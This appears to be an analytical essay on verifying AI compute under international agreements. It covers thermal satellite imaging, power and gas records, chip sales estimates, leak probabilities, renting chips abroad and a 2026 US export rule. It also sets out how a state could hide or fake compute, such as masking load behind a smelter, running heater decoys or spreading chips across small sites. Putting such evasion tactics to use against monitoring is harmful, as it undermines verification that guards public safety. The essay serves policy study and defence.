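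The British company SatVu offers thermal images with 3.5-metre pixels, about 800 of which would fit in one Landsat thermal pixel. In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), SatVu tells investors that it can detect when a data centre starts operating, often days or weeks before the public announcement. This is plausible, since individual chillers and transformers are large enough to show up at that resolution. But nobody seems to have tested the claim independently, and SatVu had no working satellite when it made the claim in January 2026. Its first had been out of action for two years, and its second didn't launch until 30 March.

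SatVu also says that its monitoring works regardless of weather, although clouds block thermal infrared. Its main example is a bitcoin mine in Texas, which shows that a site can give off a lot of heat without doing any AI computing. According to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, the largest American mine uses 700 megawatts, none of it for AI. That is more than four times as much as the operating buildings at Horinger use.

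The type of cooling affects how much heat a satellite can detect. Dry coolers blow air over hot metal, which radiates infrared. Cooling towers shed most of their heat by evaporating water, so their surfaces stay cooler. Evaporating a kilogram of water takes about 2.4 million joules, so a 100-megawatt site that relied entirely on evaporation would lose about 42 litres a second, or 3,600 cubic metres a day. Its infrared signal would be weaker, but the water company would have a record of its unusually high water use. A site could also release its heat into the sea. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, conclude that satellites would probably miss the heat of an underwater data centre except in shallow, calm water, but could observe its construction.

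### Generating power on site

A concealer could avoid the utility by generating electricity on site, but somebody would still have to supply the fuel. If gas turbines turn 35% of their fuel's energy into electricity, 100 megawatts of power requires 286 megawatts of gas, or about 27,000 cubic metres an hour. A pipeline company would meter that gas, and the turbine manufacturer would have a record of selling the turbines.

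Generating power on site also makes the heat problem worse. The turbines would release 186 megawatts as waste heat, and the 100 megawatts of electricity they generated would become heat in the computers. The site would give off almost three times as much heat as one that bought its electricity from the grid. Nuclear reactors also release a lot of waste heat, though they need very little fuel. Solar panels don't burn fuel, but they would have to cover several square kilometres to supply 100 megawatts around the clock, and the site would need huge batteries for the night.

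Wasil and colleagues also mention putting the data centre inside a power plant. Its electricity would never pass through a customer's meter, and its heat would be small compared with the plant's own. But the plant would send less electricity to the grid than its fuel use would suggest. A 1,000-megawatt coal plant might normally use 50 megawatts itself and send 950 to the grid. With a 100-megawatt data centre inside, it would burn the same coal but send only 850. A grid operator could spot the difference by comparing the plant's output with its coal deliveries, but the shortfall would be harder to notice if the plant often ran below full power.

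### Hiding behind a smelter

Heavy industry hides a data centre's electricity use better because its own demand is large and steady. An aluminium smelter that makes 500,000 tonnes a year, at about 13.5 megawatt-hours per tonne, draws roughly 770 megawatts. Adding a 100-megawatt data centre would raise the site's electricity use by 13%. A utility would notice the increase but could easily mistake it for an expansion of the smelter.

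The smelter could avoid even that increase by making less aluminium. Diverting 100 megawatts to computing for a year would cut its output by about 65,000 tonnes, worth some $160 million at an assumed $2,500 a tonne. It would also buy about 130,000 tonnes less alumina, the refined ore used to make aluminium. Its electricity bill would look normal, but its suppliers and customers would notice the drop in business. If the alumina came from abroad, the exporting country's customs records would also show the drop in purchases.

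A private company would have trouble explaining the missing metal to its shareholders, but a government that owned both the smelter and the utility could falsify the domestic accounts. Foreign alumina suppliers might assume that orders fell because of an ordinary production cut. To find the data centre, an outsider would have to suspect that particular smelter and compare its electricity use with its output, and few outsiders have both figures.

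### What would a fake load cost?

Working chips need electricity, but electricity doesn't need chips to turn into heat. Engineers test generators with load banks, which are large electric heaters with fans. A bluffer could run 100 megawatts of them for a year. At $60 per megawatt-hour, the electricity would cost

100 MW × 8,760 hours × $60 per MWh ≈ $53 million

If the bluffer copied the 60 to 80% average use of real data centres, the bill would fall to between $32 million and $42 million. The heaters and grid connection would cost extra, but the bluffer wouldn't need AI chips.

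In Epoch AI's cost model, a real 100-megawatt site costs about $3.8 billion before it uses any electricity. Faking that much electricity demand would cost about 1.4% of that for one year, and $530 million, or 14%, for ten years. A real site would also have electricity costs on top of the $3.8 billion.

A bitcoin mine would make a more convincing decoy than heaters. It has real computers and cooling, and the bitcoin would cover some or all of its cost. An outsider with only a monthly meter reading or a thermal image couldn't tell it from an AI data centre of the same size.

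Neither power use nor a photograph of the roof can identify the chips in a real AI data centre, and total power use doesn't show what they are computing. Baker and colleagues suggest that detailed power measurements could help distinguish AI development from everyday use. When thousands of chips train a model together, they often pause at the same moment, and Meta's engineers reported that such pauses could change a data centre's demand by tens of megawatts almost instantly. A monthly bill averages out these swings, and batteries can smooth them before they reach the grid, so an inspector would need a meter inside the site.

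## How much harder is it to hide or fake every indicator at once?

The physical indicators depend on one another, so anyone who hides or fakes one has to change the others to match. AI chips need enough power and cooling to run, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains why the cooling equipment has to stand outdoors. A rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips uses over 100 kilowatts on about half a square metre of floor, and produces too much heat to blow out through the walls. The chips also have to come from a manufacturer whose total sales outsiders can estimate.

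Outsiders can use these links to test a claim. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (September 2026) cited people familiar with a plan to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre DeepSeek was building. Epoch AI expects a future building at Huawei's Horinger campus to run about 76,000 chips of the same type, which would add about 37,000 H100-equivalents and 135 megawatts. At those ratios, DeepSeek's cluster would provide about 78,000 H100-equivalents and need about 280 megawatts. If the report is right, satellite pictures should eventually show a site in the region with about as much cooling as Huawei's four main buildings at Horinger. If the finished site has only 50 megawatts of cooling, either the plan changed or the sources were wrong.

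### Hiding 500,000 H100-equivalents

Suppose China wanted to hide 500,000 H100-equivalents, all of them Ascend 910Cs. Cottier and Bye count each 910C as 0.76 of an H100, so China would need

500,000 / 0.76 ≈ 658,000 chips

That is about 73% of the 907,000 910Cs that Epoch estimates Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026. At Horinger's 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, the hidden chips would need about 1 gigawatt of IT power, which would take six more sites of Horinger's present size.

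Hiding 658,000 chips would leave 249,000 for everyone else. Horinger has about 105,000 chips, and VNET's campus in Ulanqab would have about 162,000 if all its compute came from 910Cs. Those two sites alone would need about 267,000 chips, more than the 249,000 left.

A hidden stock of this size doesn't fit Epoch AI's central estimates, which makes it unlikely but doesn't rule it out. Most of the ranges in Epoch's *AI Chip Sales* extend to about 1.5 times the central figure. If that holds for the 910C, Huawei could have sold as many as 1.36 million. Huawei has also kept selling chips since March, and the visible sites may hold fewer chips than Epoch estimates.

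China could also use smuggled Nvidia chips, which are harder to count. Epoch AI's median estimate of chips smuggled by the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, which is more than the hidden stock in this example. If the smuggled chips were all B200s, China would need only 200,000 and about 400 megawatts. But at Epoch's median, the secret programme would have to obtain about three-quarters of the smuggled supply, leaving little for the many other Chinese buyers.

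### Where the constraint stops binding

A much smaller hidden stock would barely affect the totals:

| | 500,000 H100-equivalents | 20,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C chips | 658,000 | 26,000 |
| Share of estimated 910C sales to March 2026 | 73% | 3% |
| IT power | about 1,050 megawatts | 42 megawatts |
| Sites of Horinger's present size | 6 | a quarter of one |
| Cost at Horinger's rate | about $40 billion | about $1.6 billion |

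The smaller stock would fit in one building. According to Epoch AI, Horinger's first building had about 19,000 H100-equivalents and used 42 megawatts when it opened in June 2025.

Epoch's estimate of Huawei's total sales isn't accurate enough to reveal 26,000 missing 910Cs, or about 20,000 H100-equivalents. If Huawei had sold 1.5 times as many 910Cs as Epoch estimates, the extra 454,000 chips would provide about 345,000 H100-equivalents. The estimate is therefore of little use even for detecting hidden stocks well above 20,000 H100-equivalents.

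Satellite images remain useful for smaller stocks. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, so a 42-megawatt building should be visible. But they cite an estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above that size, and an analyst would still have to work out which one was secretly training AI. They conclude that outsiders can't rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They suggest a million chips as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, because about that many may remain unaccounted for worldwide.

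The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that under its proposed deal between the United States and China, China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without leaving unambiguous evidence, even with competent American enforcement. These figures are taken from a reader's comment on the group's *Plan A* that quotes the estimate. Epoch's figures imply that the world had roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the same percentages would be 20,000 to 280,000 H100-equivalents. This range is only a guide to scale because the estimate concerns a future deal, and the group acknowledges substantial uncertainty about covert projects.

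### When do several sources count as one?

Suppose three organisations each report signs of a secret data centre. In the earlier suppression example, a sighting had a probability of 0.3 with a programme and 0.05 without one, so each sighting favoured a programme by 6 to 1. Three independent sightings would favour it by 6 × 6 × 6, or 216 to 1, and would raise an outsider's estimate that the programme exists from 20% to 98%. But if two of the organisations had only repeated the first one's report, the ratio would still be 6 to 1 and the estimate should rise only to 60%.

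The general rule for two observations, *A* and *B*, is

*L*(*A* and *B*) = *L*(*A*) × *L*(*B* given *A*)

The last term is the likelihood ratio for *B* once *A* is known. If the second organisation always copies the first, it will report a sighting whether or not there is a programme, so this term is 1. If it copies half the time and investigates for itself the other half, the term is

(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.65 / 0.525 ≈ 1.2

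So even a second organisation that does its own work half the time adds very little, unless outsiders can tell which reports it copied.

Public research on AI compute depends heavily on Epoch. The FAS satellite study draws on Epoch's data-centre project, to which the study's author contributed. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch's figures for chips and buildings. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* converts chips into H100-equivalents using Epoch's method, which compares the chips' advertised peak speeds. If Huawei's chips fall further short of their advertised speed than Nvidia's do, ChinaTalk and Epoch will both overestimate China's compute, and comparing their totals won't reveal the mistake.

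The same problem can arise within a single study. Cottier and Bye checked their Horinger estimate by noting that it would account for 11% of the 910Cs Huawei had sold. But nobody has counted the chips in those buildings. Cottier and Bye used the same sales estimates to infer which chips were probably there, so their check can't confirm that the racks contain 910Cs. The figure of 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, used in the example above, also assumes that they do.

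The evidence that another building at Horinger was nearly finished comes from more independent sources. A satellite picture from August 2026 showed little construction activity there, and in September a local government announced that the building's official acceptance filing was complete. The satellite company and the local government had different information and different reasons for collecting it. But neither the picture nor the announcement could show outsiders what was in the racks.

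Hiding everything is also harder when the traces are independent. Suppose a concealer has a 70% chance of hiding each of four traces: the chips, the power use, the building and the staff. If the four chances are independent, it has only a 24% chance of hiding them all (0.7⁴). If one ministry controls all the evidence, a concealer that can hide one trace may be able to hide the rest, and the chance could be close to 70%.

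### What would a consistent fake cost?

A bluffer who wanted to appear to have the 500,000 H100-equivalents would spend about $12.6 billion on empty buildings with working cooling, nearly a third of the $40 billion a real programme would cost. Running heaters inside the buildings would add about $550 million a year.

That might convince someone who had only satellite pictures and electricity readings, but it wouldn't explain where 658,000 chips had come from. Huawei could exaggerate its sales, but that many 910Cs would need 5.3 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and the foreign suppliers would know if they hadn't sold them. The dates would also have to match, since a cluster running in January couldn't be using chips sold in March.

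To make all these records match, the bluffer would have to buy real memory and make real chips with it. By then it would have paid most of the $40 billion and could use the chips to train models.

Memory may become a weaker check, though. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, as Chinese factories make more of it. Chinese companies would then hold more of the sales records, and Beijing could order them to change the figures.

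A bluffer could also save money by exaggerating what real chips are used for. For example, a government could present a commercial cloud company's data centre as a cluster for training a secret national model. The chips, power use and cooling would be consistent because they would all be real. Epoch says on its website, according to 404 Media, that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may leave outsiders "in the dark about who uses it". To check the government's claim, outsiders would have to ask to test the model.

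### How many people have to keep quiet?

A concealer's main problem is stopping everyone who sees the programme from talking, rather than the cost of the chips, which it wants anyway. Large sites need a lot of people. Epoch reports that OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, had about 3,000 workers on site in July 2025. Its developer planned to bring the campus to 1.2 gigawatts within two years of starting construction, which is close to the size of the hidden programme in the example.

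If each of 3,000 people independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing the programme in a given year, there would be only a 5% chance that nobody revealed it (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). With 200 people, the chance would be 82%. These results depend heavily on how loyal the people are. If each of the 3,000 had only a one-in-ten-thousand chance of revealing the programme, there would be a 74% chance that nobody did so that year.

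A government can make leaks less likely by choosing loyal staff, threatening them and telling most workers as little as possible. Electricians, for example, may know they are wiring a data centre without knowing who will use it. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective whistleblower programmes are, because that depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

A single leak can make the rest of a hidden project easier to find, because it shows outsiders where to look. They can order new satellite pictures of the site, search for its suppliers and compare old job adverts. If a developer is faking a capability, one missing trace can make outsiders doubt all the others, such as when nobody has sold the memory chips that the claimed system would need.

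But a concealer can leave the building and its electricity use visible if both look like part of an ordinary business. One gigawatt would be only about 4% of the commercial data-centre capacity that SemiAnalysis counts in China. If the chips went into some of those data centres, the concealer would mainly need to hide the chips and their use.

### Should outsiders count chips or look for buildings?

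Epoch argues that very large AI data centres are hard to keep secret because their cooling equipment is outdoors and thousands of workers from different organisations build them. It therefore considers comparisons with the secret Manhattan Project "somewhat inapt". The argument is strong for a single 1-gigawatt site, which would need more than three times the cooling of Horinger's four main buildings. It is weaker if the concealer splits the chips among at least 11 sites of less than 100 megawatts each. Epoch warns that many data centres of that size could add up to a significant amount of compute.

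In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, recommend tracking chips "rather than hoping to detect secret data centers". Their reasons are that developers may learn to train one model across many sites, secret sites may be hard to find, few companies make chips, and chips are more closely connected to AI work than buildings are. Even so, they think monitors should watch both chips and data centres in practice.

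Existing data support their preference, since Epoch has matched more than three-quarters of the world's frontier AI chips to owners, while its database of buildings covers only about 46% of compute. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, and someone trying to hide chips could move them from a declared site to a secret one.

Counting chips works for the 500,000 H100-equivalents even with rough sales estimates, because so many 910Cs would be missing. For the 20,000, it would work only with records of individual sales or chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which Scher co-wrote, proposes giving governments several years of sales records from chip manufacturers and distributors, so that they could compare the buyers with the clusters each country had declared. It argues that even a classified government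 programme probably bought its chips through a traceable channel at some point.

With complete records, investigators could notice 26,000 missing chips. But smuggled chips have false records, and Huawei's domestic sales records are in China. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that how well chip monitoring works depends on how much of the total stock it covers. Running a finished model takes relatively few chips, so inspectors would need to monitor almost every relevant cluster to detect it.

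Baker and colleagues want to combine six largely independent layers of verification. Three use equipment: security features inside chips, devices that record data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and government intelligence work. Baker and colleagues think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance on its own, though much of the equipment still needs development.

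Devices attached to known chips can't directly measure hidden ones, so inspectors looking for either hidden stock would depend more on supply records, staff and intelligence agencies. The larger programme would have thousands of potential witnesses, but the smaller one might have only a few hundred. Staff could still reveal a 20,000-chip site that had left no noticeable gap in the sales figures, if some of them knew its purpose and could safely talk to an inspector.

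Outsiders without inspectors can use chip counts to guide their search for buildings. If they found that 658,000 910Cs had gone to unknown buyers, they would know to look for about 1 gigawatt of additional cooling. If a thorough search found none, the chips might be in storage, like the Nvidia H200s in Hong Kong, and adding nothing to China's working compute.

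## Where would a determined concealer still succeed?

Outsiders would have a good chance of noticing a new 1-gigawatt programme with 500,000 H100-equivalents of its own. They would be much less likely to notice one that used a publicly known data centre, rented chips in another country, or needed only a few thousand chips because its methods had improved.

### What are the chips at a known site doing?

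A satellite picture of a working data centre doesn't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Suppose Huawei set aside a tenth of the compute at Horinger, or about 8,100 H100-equivalents, for a secret project. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, those chips could finish a 10²⁵-FLOP training run in about five weeks. The site would look the same from above, and existing estimates would already include the chip sales.

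Arms-control negotiators have long faced a similar problem. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines 24 technologies that armed forces use, nearly all of which also have civilian uses, and describes each by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It is high for battleships, which look nothing like cargo ships, and low for many military drones, which look the same as civilian ones. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

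When a technology's civilian and military uses look alike, inspectors have to examine it more closely. If it is also widely used, close inspection exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone". They found that states had failed to agree on limits for almost every technology in it, including drones and cyber weapons. Civilian and military nuclear programmes are also hard to tell apart, but few industries use nuclear technology, so states could accept intrusive inspections.

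The comparison isn't exact, because training and serving customers can both be civilian activities. But the same chips can do either, and an operator can switch between them without altering the building. Inspectors who looked closely enough to tell the difference might also see customers' data and the developer's trade secrets. That would put AI data centres in or near the dead zone. An agreement that covered only the few hundred largest sites might be easier to accept, because most businesses would never be inspected.

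Serving customers does leave traces, because people use the product and pay for it. If outsiders know a developer's revenue and prices, they can estimate how many tokens it sells and roughly how many chips that takes. The developer could be using the remaining chips for training.

However, the remainder is large even at labs with nothing to hide. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and development. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a later dataset that estimates the total compute leading developers use for research, training and serving customers. Outsiders can therefore put a rough limit on how much a developer could be training, but having far more chips than its sales require isn't suspicious in itself. The developer may also be working on a model that it doesn't intend to release.

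### Getting more out of the same chips

Better training methods leave no physical trace. If training efficiency triples every year, reaching a given capability takes a ninth of the compute after two years. A hidden stock of 20,000 H100-equivalents would need about 145 days for a 10²⁶-FLOP training run. Two years later, it could train an equally good model in about 16 days.

Threefold a year is close to the best-known estimate. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is an efficiency gain of 2.8 times a year, or eight times over two years. But the 95% interval for the halving time runs from five to 14 months, so the two-year gain could be from about 3 to 28 times.

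A small programme may gain less than this. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations of the same period and attributed most of the improvement to the transformer, the architecture Google published in 2017, whose advantage over older designs grows with compute. They concluded that small models had improved far more slowly than others had assumed.

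The current rate for large models may be higher, if better methods explain much of the recent acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining loss.

Better methods help a concealer catch up only if its rival lacks them. If a concealer has a tenth of its rival's compute and both become three times as efficient, its effective compute is still a tenth of the rival's. Methods are hard to keep private for long because researchers change jobs and outsiders study released models. A concealer that hires nobody from abroad and releases nothing can keep its methods secret for longer, but it also learns less from everyone else.

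China's position suggests that chips still matter a lot. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that China will own less than 5% as much compute as the US in 2026. To make up for that with methods alone, Chinese developers would need to be more than 20 times as efficient as American ones. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, an account of a tour of Chinese AI companies, reports that compute shortages are holding those companies back. It cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the whole Chinese AI industry.

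Compute remains a fair guide to which country is ahead, but it is a poorer guide to whether a country has reached a particular level of capability, such as being able to break into well-defended computer networks. That ability is still dangerous when a rival has a better model. Outsiders who are mainly concerned with an absolute level like this have to lower the number of chips they treat as worrying each year, and that number may eventually fall below what they can detect.

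### Chips in someone else's country

A Chinese company can train a model on chips that never enter China. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. Those chips are equivalent to about 37,000 H100s, or nearly half the compute in Huawei's operating buildings at Horinger. But an analyst relying on customs records and satellite pictures would count them as Japan's.

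King estimates how large this gap could be. Companies sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide between 2022 and the end of 2025. King subtracts the chips that went to China or to companies that don't offer cloud services, which leaves about 16 million. The leading American AI labs use about 5 million of those. After a further correction for smaller buyers, about 9 million remain available to rent.

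That figure is a very loose upper bound on what Chinese companies could be renting, because it assumes they rent everything available. King's lower bound, based on reported deals, is 670,000, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to that. ChinaTalk's simulation gives about 1 million. Even the lower bound is about as large as Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 for chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Adding 670,000 to the roughly 1.9 million that Epoch's central figures imply China owned would raise the total by more than a third.

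Analysts can also estimate the rented share from demand. If Chinese companies need more compute to run their AI services than China owns, they are probably renting the difference. A ChinaTalk analyst estimated Chinese demand at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, nearly the same as a colleague's estimate of supply. The two didn't compare numbers until both had finished, which makes their agreement stronger evidence. The analyst still considers the demand method less precise and warns that both estimates could be wrong.

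Subtracting the compute China owns makes the result even more uncertain. Epoch estimates that China owned 1.5 million to 2.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If ChinaTalk's figure refers to about the same date, Chinese companies could be renting anywhere from none to 1.3 million.

Renting does reveal the customer to the provider, which may be a listed company that wants to tell investors about a big contract. The Carnegie Endowment counts at least 11 state-linked Chinese entities that sought restricted American technology through cloud services. Reuters had identified 11 in 2024 from public tender documents. Most rentals have been legal, so customers had little reason to hide them.

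### What will the November 2026 rule put on file?

Until recently, the American government had no licence records for these rentals. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, decided in 2009 that selling access to computing power was not an export. A data centre could therefore offer customers remote use of chips that would have needed a licence to be shipped to them, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). ChinaTalk argued that Washington needed to know what cloud providers were doing even if it didn't want to restrict them.

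A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 changes this. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on American technology. The law firm summary *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) says that, under the main test, a seller needs a licence if it knows that its advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

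The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

At that size, a 10²⁵-FLOP training run would take just over a year. The threshold applies to the total across data centres linked to work as one. Any rental large enough to complete serious training in a few weeks should therefore require a licence, if the seller knows about it.

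The rule could create several kinds of record:

- **Licence applications.** A BIS rule from January 2026 already makes some chip exporters list remote users with ties to China and seven other places, according to the Federal Register (2026), the American government's official journal. BIS could ask for similar lists under the new rule.
- **Checks on customers.** Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes a requirement for data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including any indirect ownership. A Chinese company that rents through a subsidiary in Singapore should therefore appear in the provider's files.
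- **Sales to five more countries.** Exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Sales to American-owned companies there are exempt, but exporters have to report them.

Data centres that already provide this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they comply, BIS will have a nearly complete record of large existing rentals, which should let officials narrow King's range considerably.

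Outsiders may see little of it, because American export law generally keeps licence applications confidential. Some licence records became public in November 2026 only because a congressional committee released them. Providers may also be cautious about what they file. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legality of past deployments, so a provider that applies now might worry about admitting to an earlier violation.

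The rule also gives Chinese customers a reason to hide rentals they used to discuss openly. A customer that expects a refusal could rent through a front company, and outside observers would then lose the press reports and tender documents without getting a truthful licence record in return. The government can catch some of these cases because the customer doesn't control the provider's payment records, support staff or network logs. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so the rule's details could still change.

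American authority over data centres is wide but incomplete. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) presents data on 775 data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operate 48% of them, weighted by investment. Washington can put pressure on those operators directly, and on many of the others through rules on chips. The 48% is a first estimate from public data, and investment is a rough stand-in for compute.

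### Small and scattered programmes

Public sources can't rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Even 100,000 would be less than a tenth of the compute at SpaceX's Colossus 2. A programme that size could train a model to match the best of two or three years ago, and perhaps a better one if its methods were good. It would be unlikely to overtake the leading labs while they kept using far more compute.

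Spreading training over many sites weakens every indicator that relies on the size of a facility. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, recommends relying more on whistleblowers, chip tracking and forensic accounting, which don't depend on there being one large building. The developer still has to buy the chips and pay people to maintain them, and more sites usually mean more landlords, suppliers and technicians. But each of these parties sees only a small, ordinary-looking part of the project.

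A concealer may not need to train a large model, because it could adapt a capable open-weight model in private. Kimi K3 needs only 35 H100s to load, far too few to show up in trade data, power records or satellite pictures. Outsiders could test the public version to learn what the concealer started with, but they would have little chance of seeing what it added. Any other evidence would have to come from staff or from the effects of using the model.

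### Slow buildings and fast models

Construction gives observers months of warning, as it did at Horinger and even at xAI's first Colossus site. New chips also take time to come into use. In estimating OpenAI's compute, Epoch AI allows several months between Nvidia recording a sale and OpenAI being able to use the chips.

Once the chips are running, a developer can make progress much faster than public evidence of it appears. A site with as much compute as Colossus 2, about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, could finish a 10²⁶-FLOP run in under three days. The developer would also need time to prepare the run, continue training the model afterwards and test it, but could do all this between two quarterly financial reports, and perhaps between two monthly releases of customs data. Neither source would reveal the work anyway, because the developer wouldn't have bought anything.

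Outsiders therefore know more about what a developer could do soon than about what it has just done. If they wait for proof of a new capability, they will often learn of it from the developer's announcement. A government that needs more notice has to start planning for what a site could produce as soon as the site opens, even though this means preparing for many models that nobody trains.

A concealer can't exploit this difference in speed indefinitely, because another large increase in compute requires buying more chips and putting up more buildings, which gives outsiders a new warning.

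### Listed firms, unlisted firms and states

A developer's legal position affects which of these methods it can use:

| | Listed firm | Unlisted firm | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training in secret at a known data centre | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| Keeping better methods private | Hard for long | Hard for long | Easier |
| Renting compute abroad unnoticed | Hard for very large deals | Easier | Risky |
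| Running a small secret programme | Easy to pay for | Depends on its investors | Easiest |
| Improving a model before evidence appears | Easy | Easy | Easy once it controls the chips |

A listed firm has to publish accounts, so it can't easily hide its total spending. Epoch AI relies partly on capital spending to estimate how many Nvidia chips Microsoft, Amazon and other large buyers own. But the accounts don't separate training from serving customers, and a firm can still hide a small programme in them well. Amazon spent over $100 billion on property and equipment in 2025, and a stock of 20,000 H100-equivalents, at about $1.6 billion, would be less than 2% of that.

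An unlisted firm such as ByteDance doesn't have to publish accounts comparable to a listed firm's, so outsiders look at other evidence. Epoch AI estimated xAI's chips from the capacity of its data centres, and OpenAI's from the megawatts available to it. Suppliers can also reveal what an unlisted firm uses. Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* says that OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their compute from cloud companies, several of which are listed. A firm that rents from private providers in several countries is harder to track, and it doesn't have to explain the contracts to public shareholders.

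A state is best placed to use a visible data centre for something other than its apparent purpose. It can take over part of a commercial site, order the operator to keep quiet and compensate the company for lost business. It can also stop researchers from travelling or publishing, which keeps new methods in the country for longer. Epoch relies on Nvidia's reported revenue to track the company's sales to China. Beijing can't alter those figures, but they don't show who ended up using the chips.

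Renting chips abroad suits a state less well, because a foreign provider could pass its records to its own government or cut off access during a training run. A state with something important to hide would probably rather use fewer chips at home, where it controls the staff and the records. It would then have to accept a weaker programme or take chips from its own companies, whose customers might notice slower AI services.
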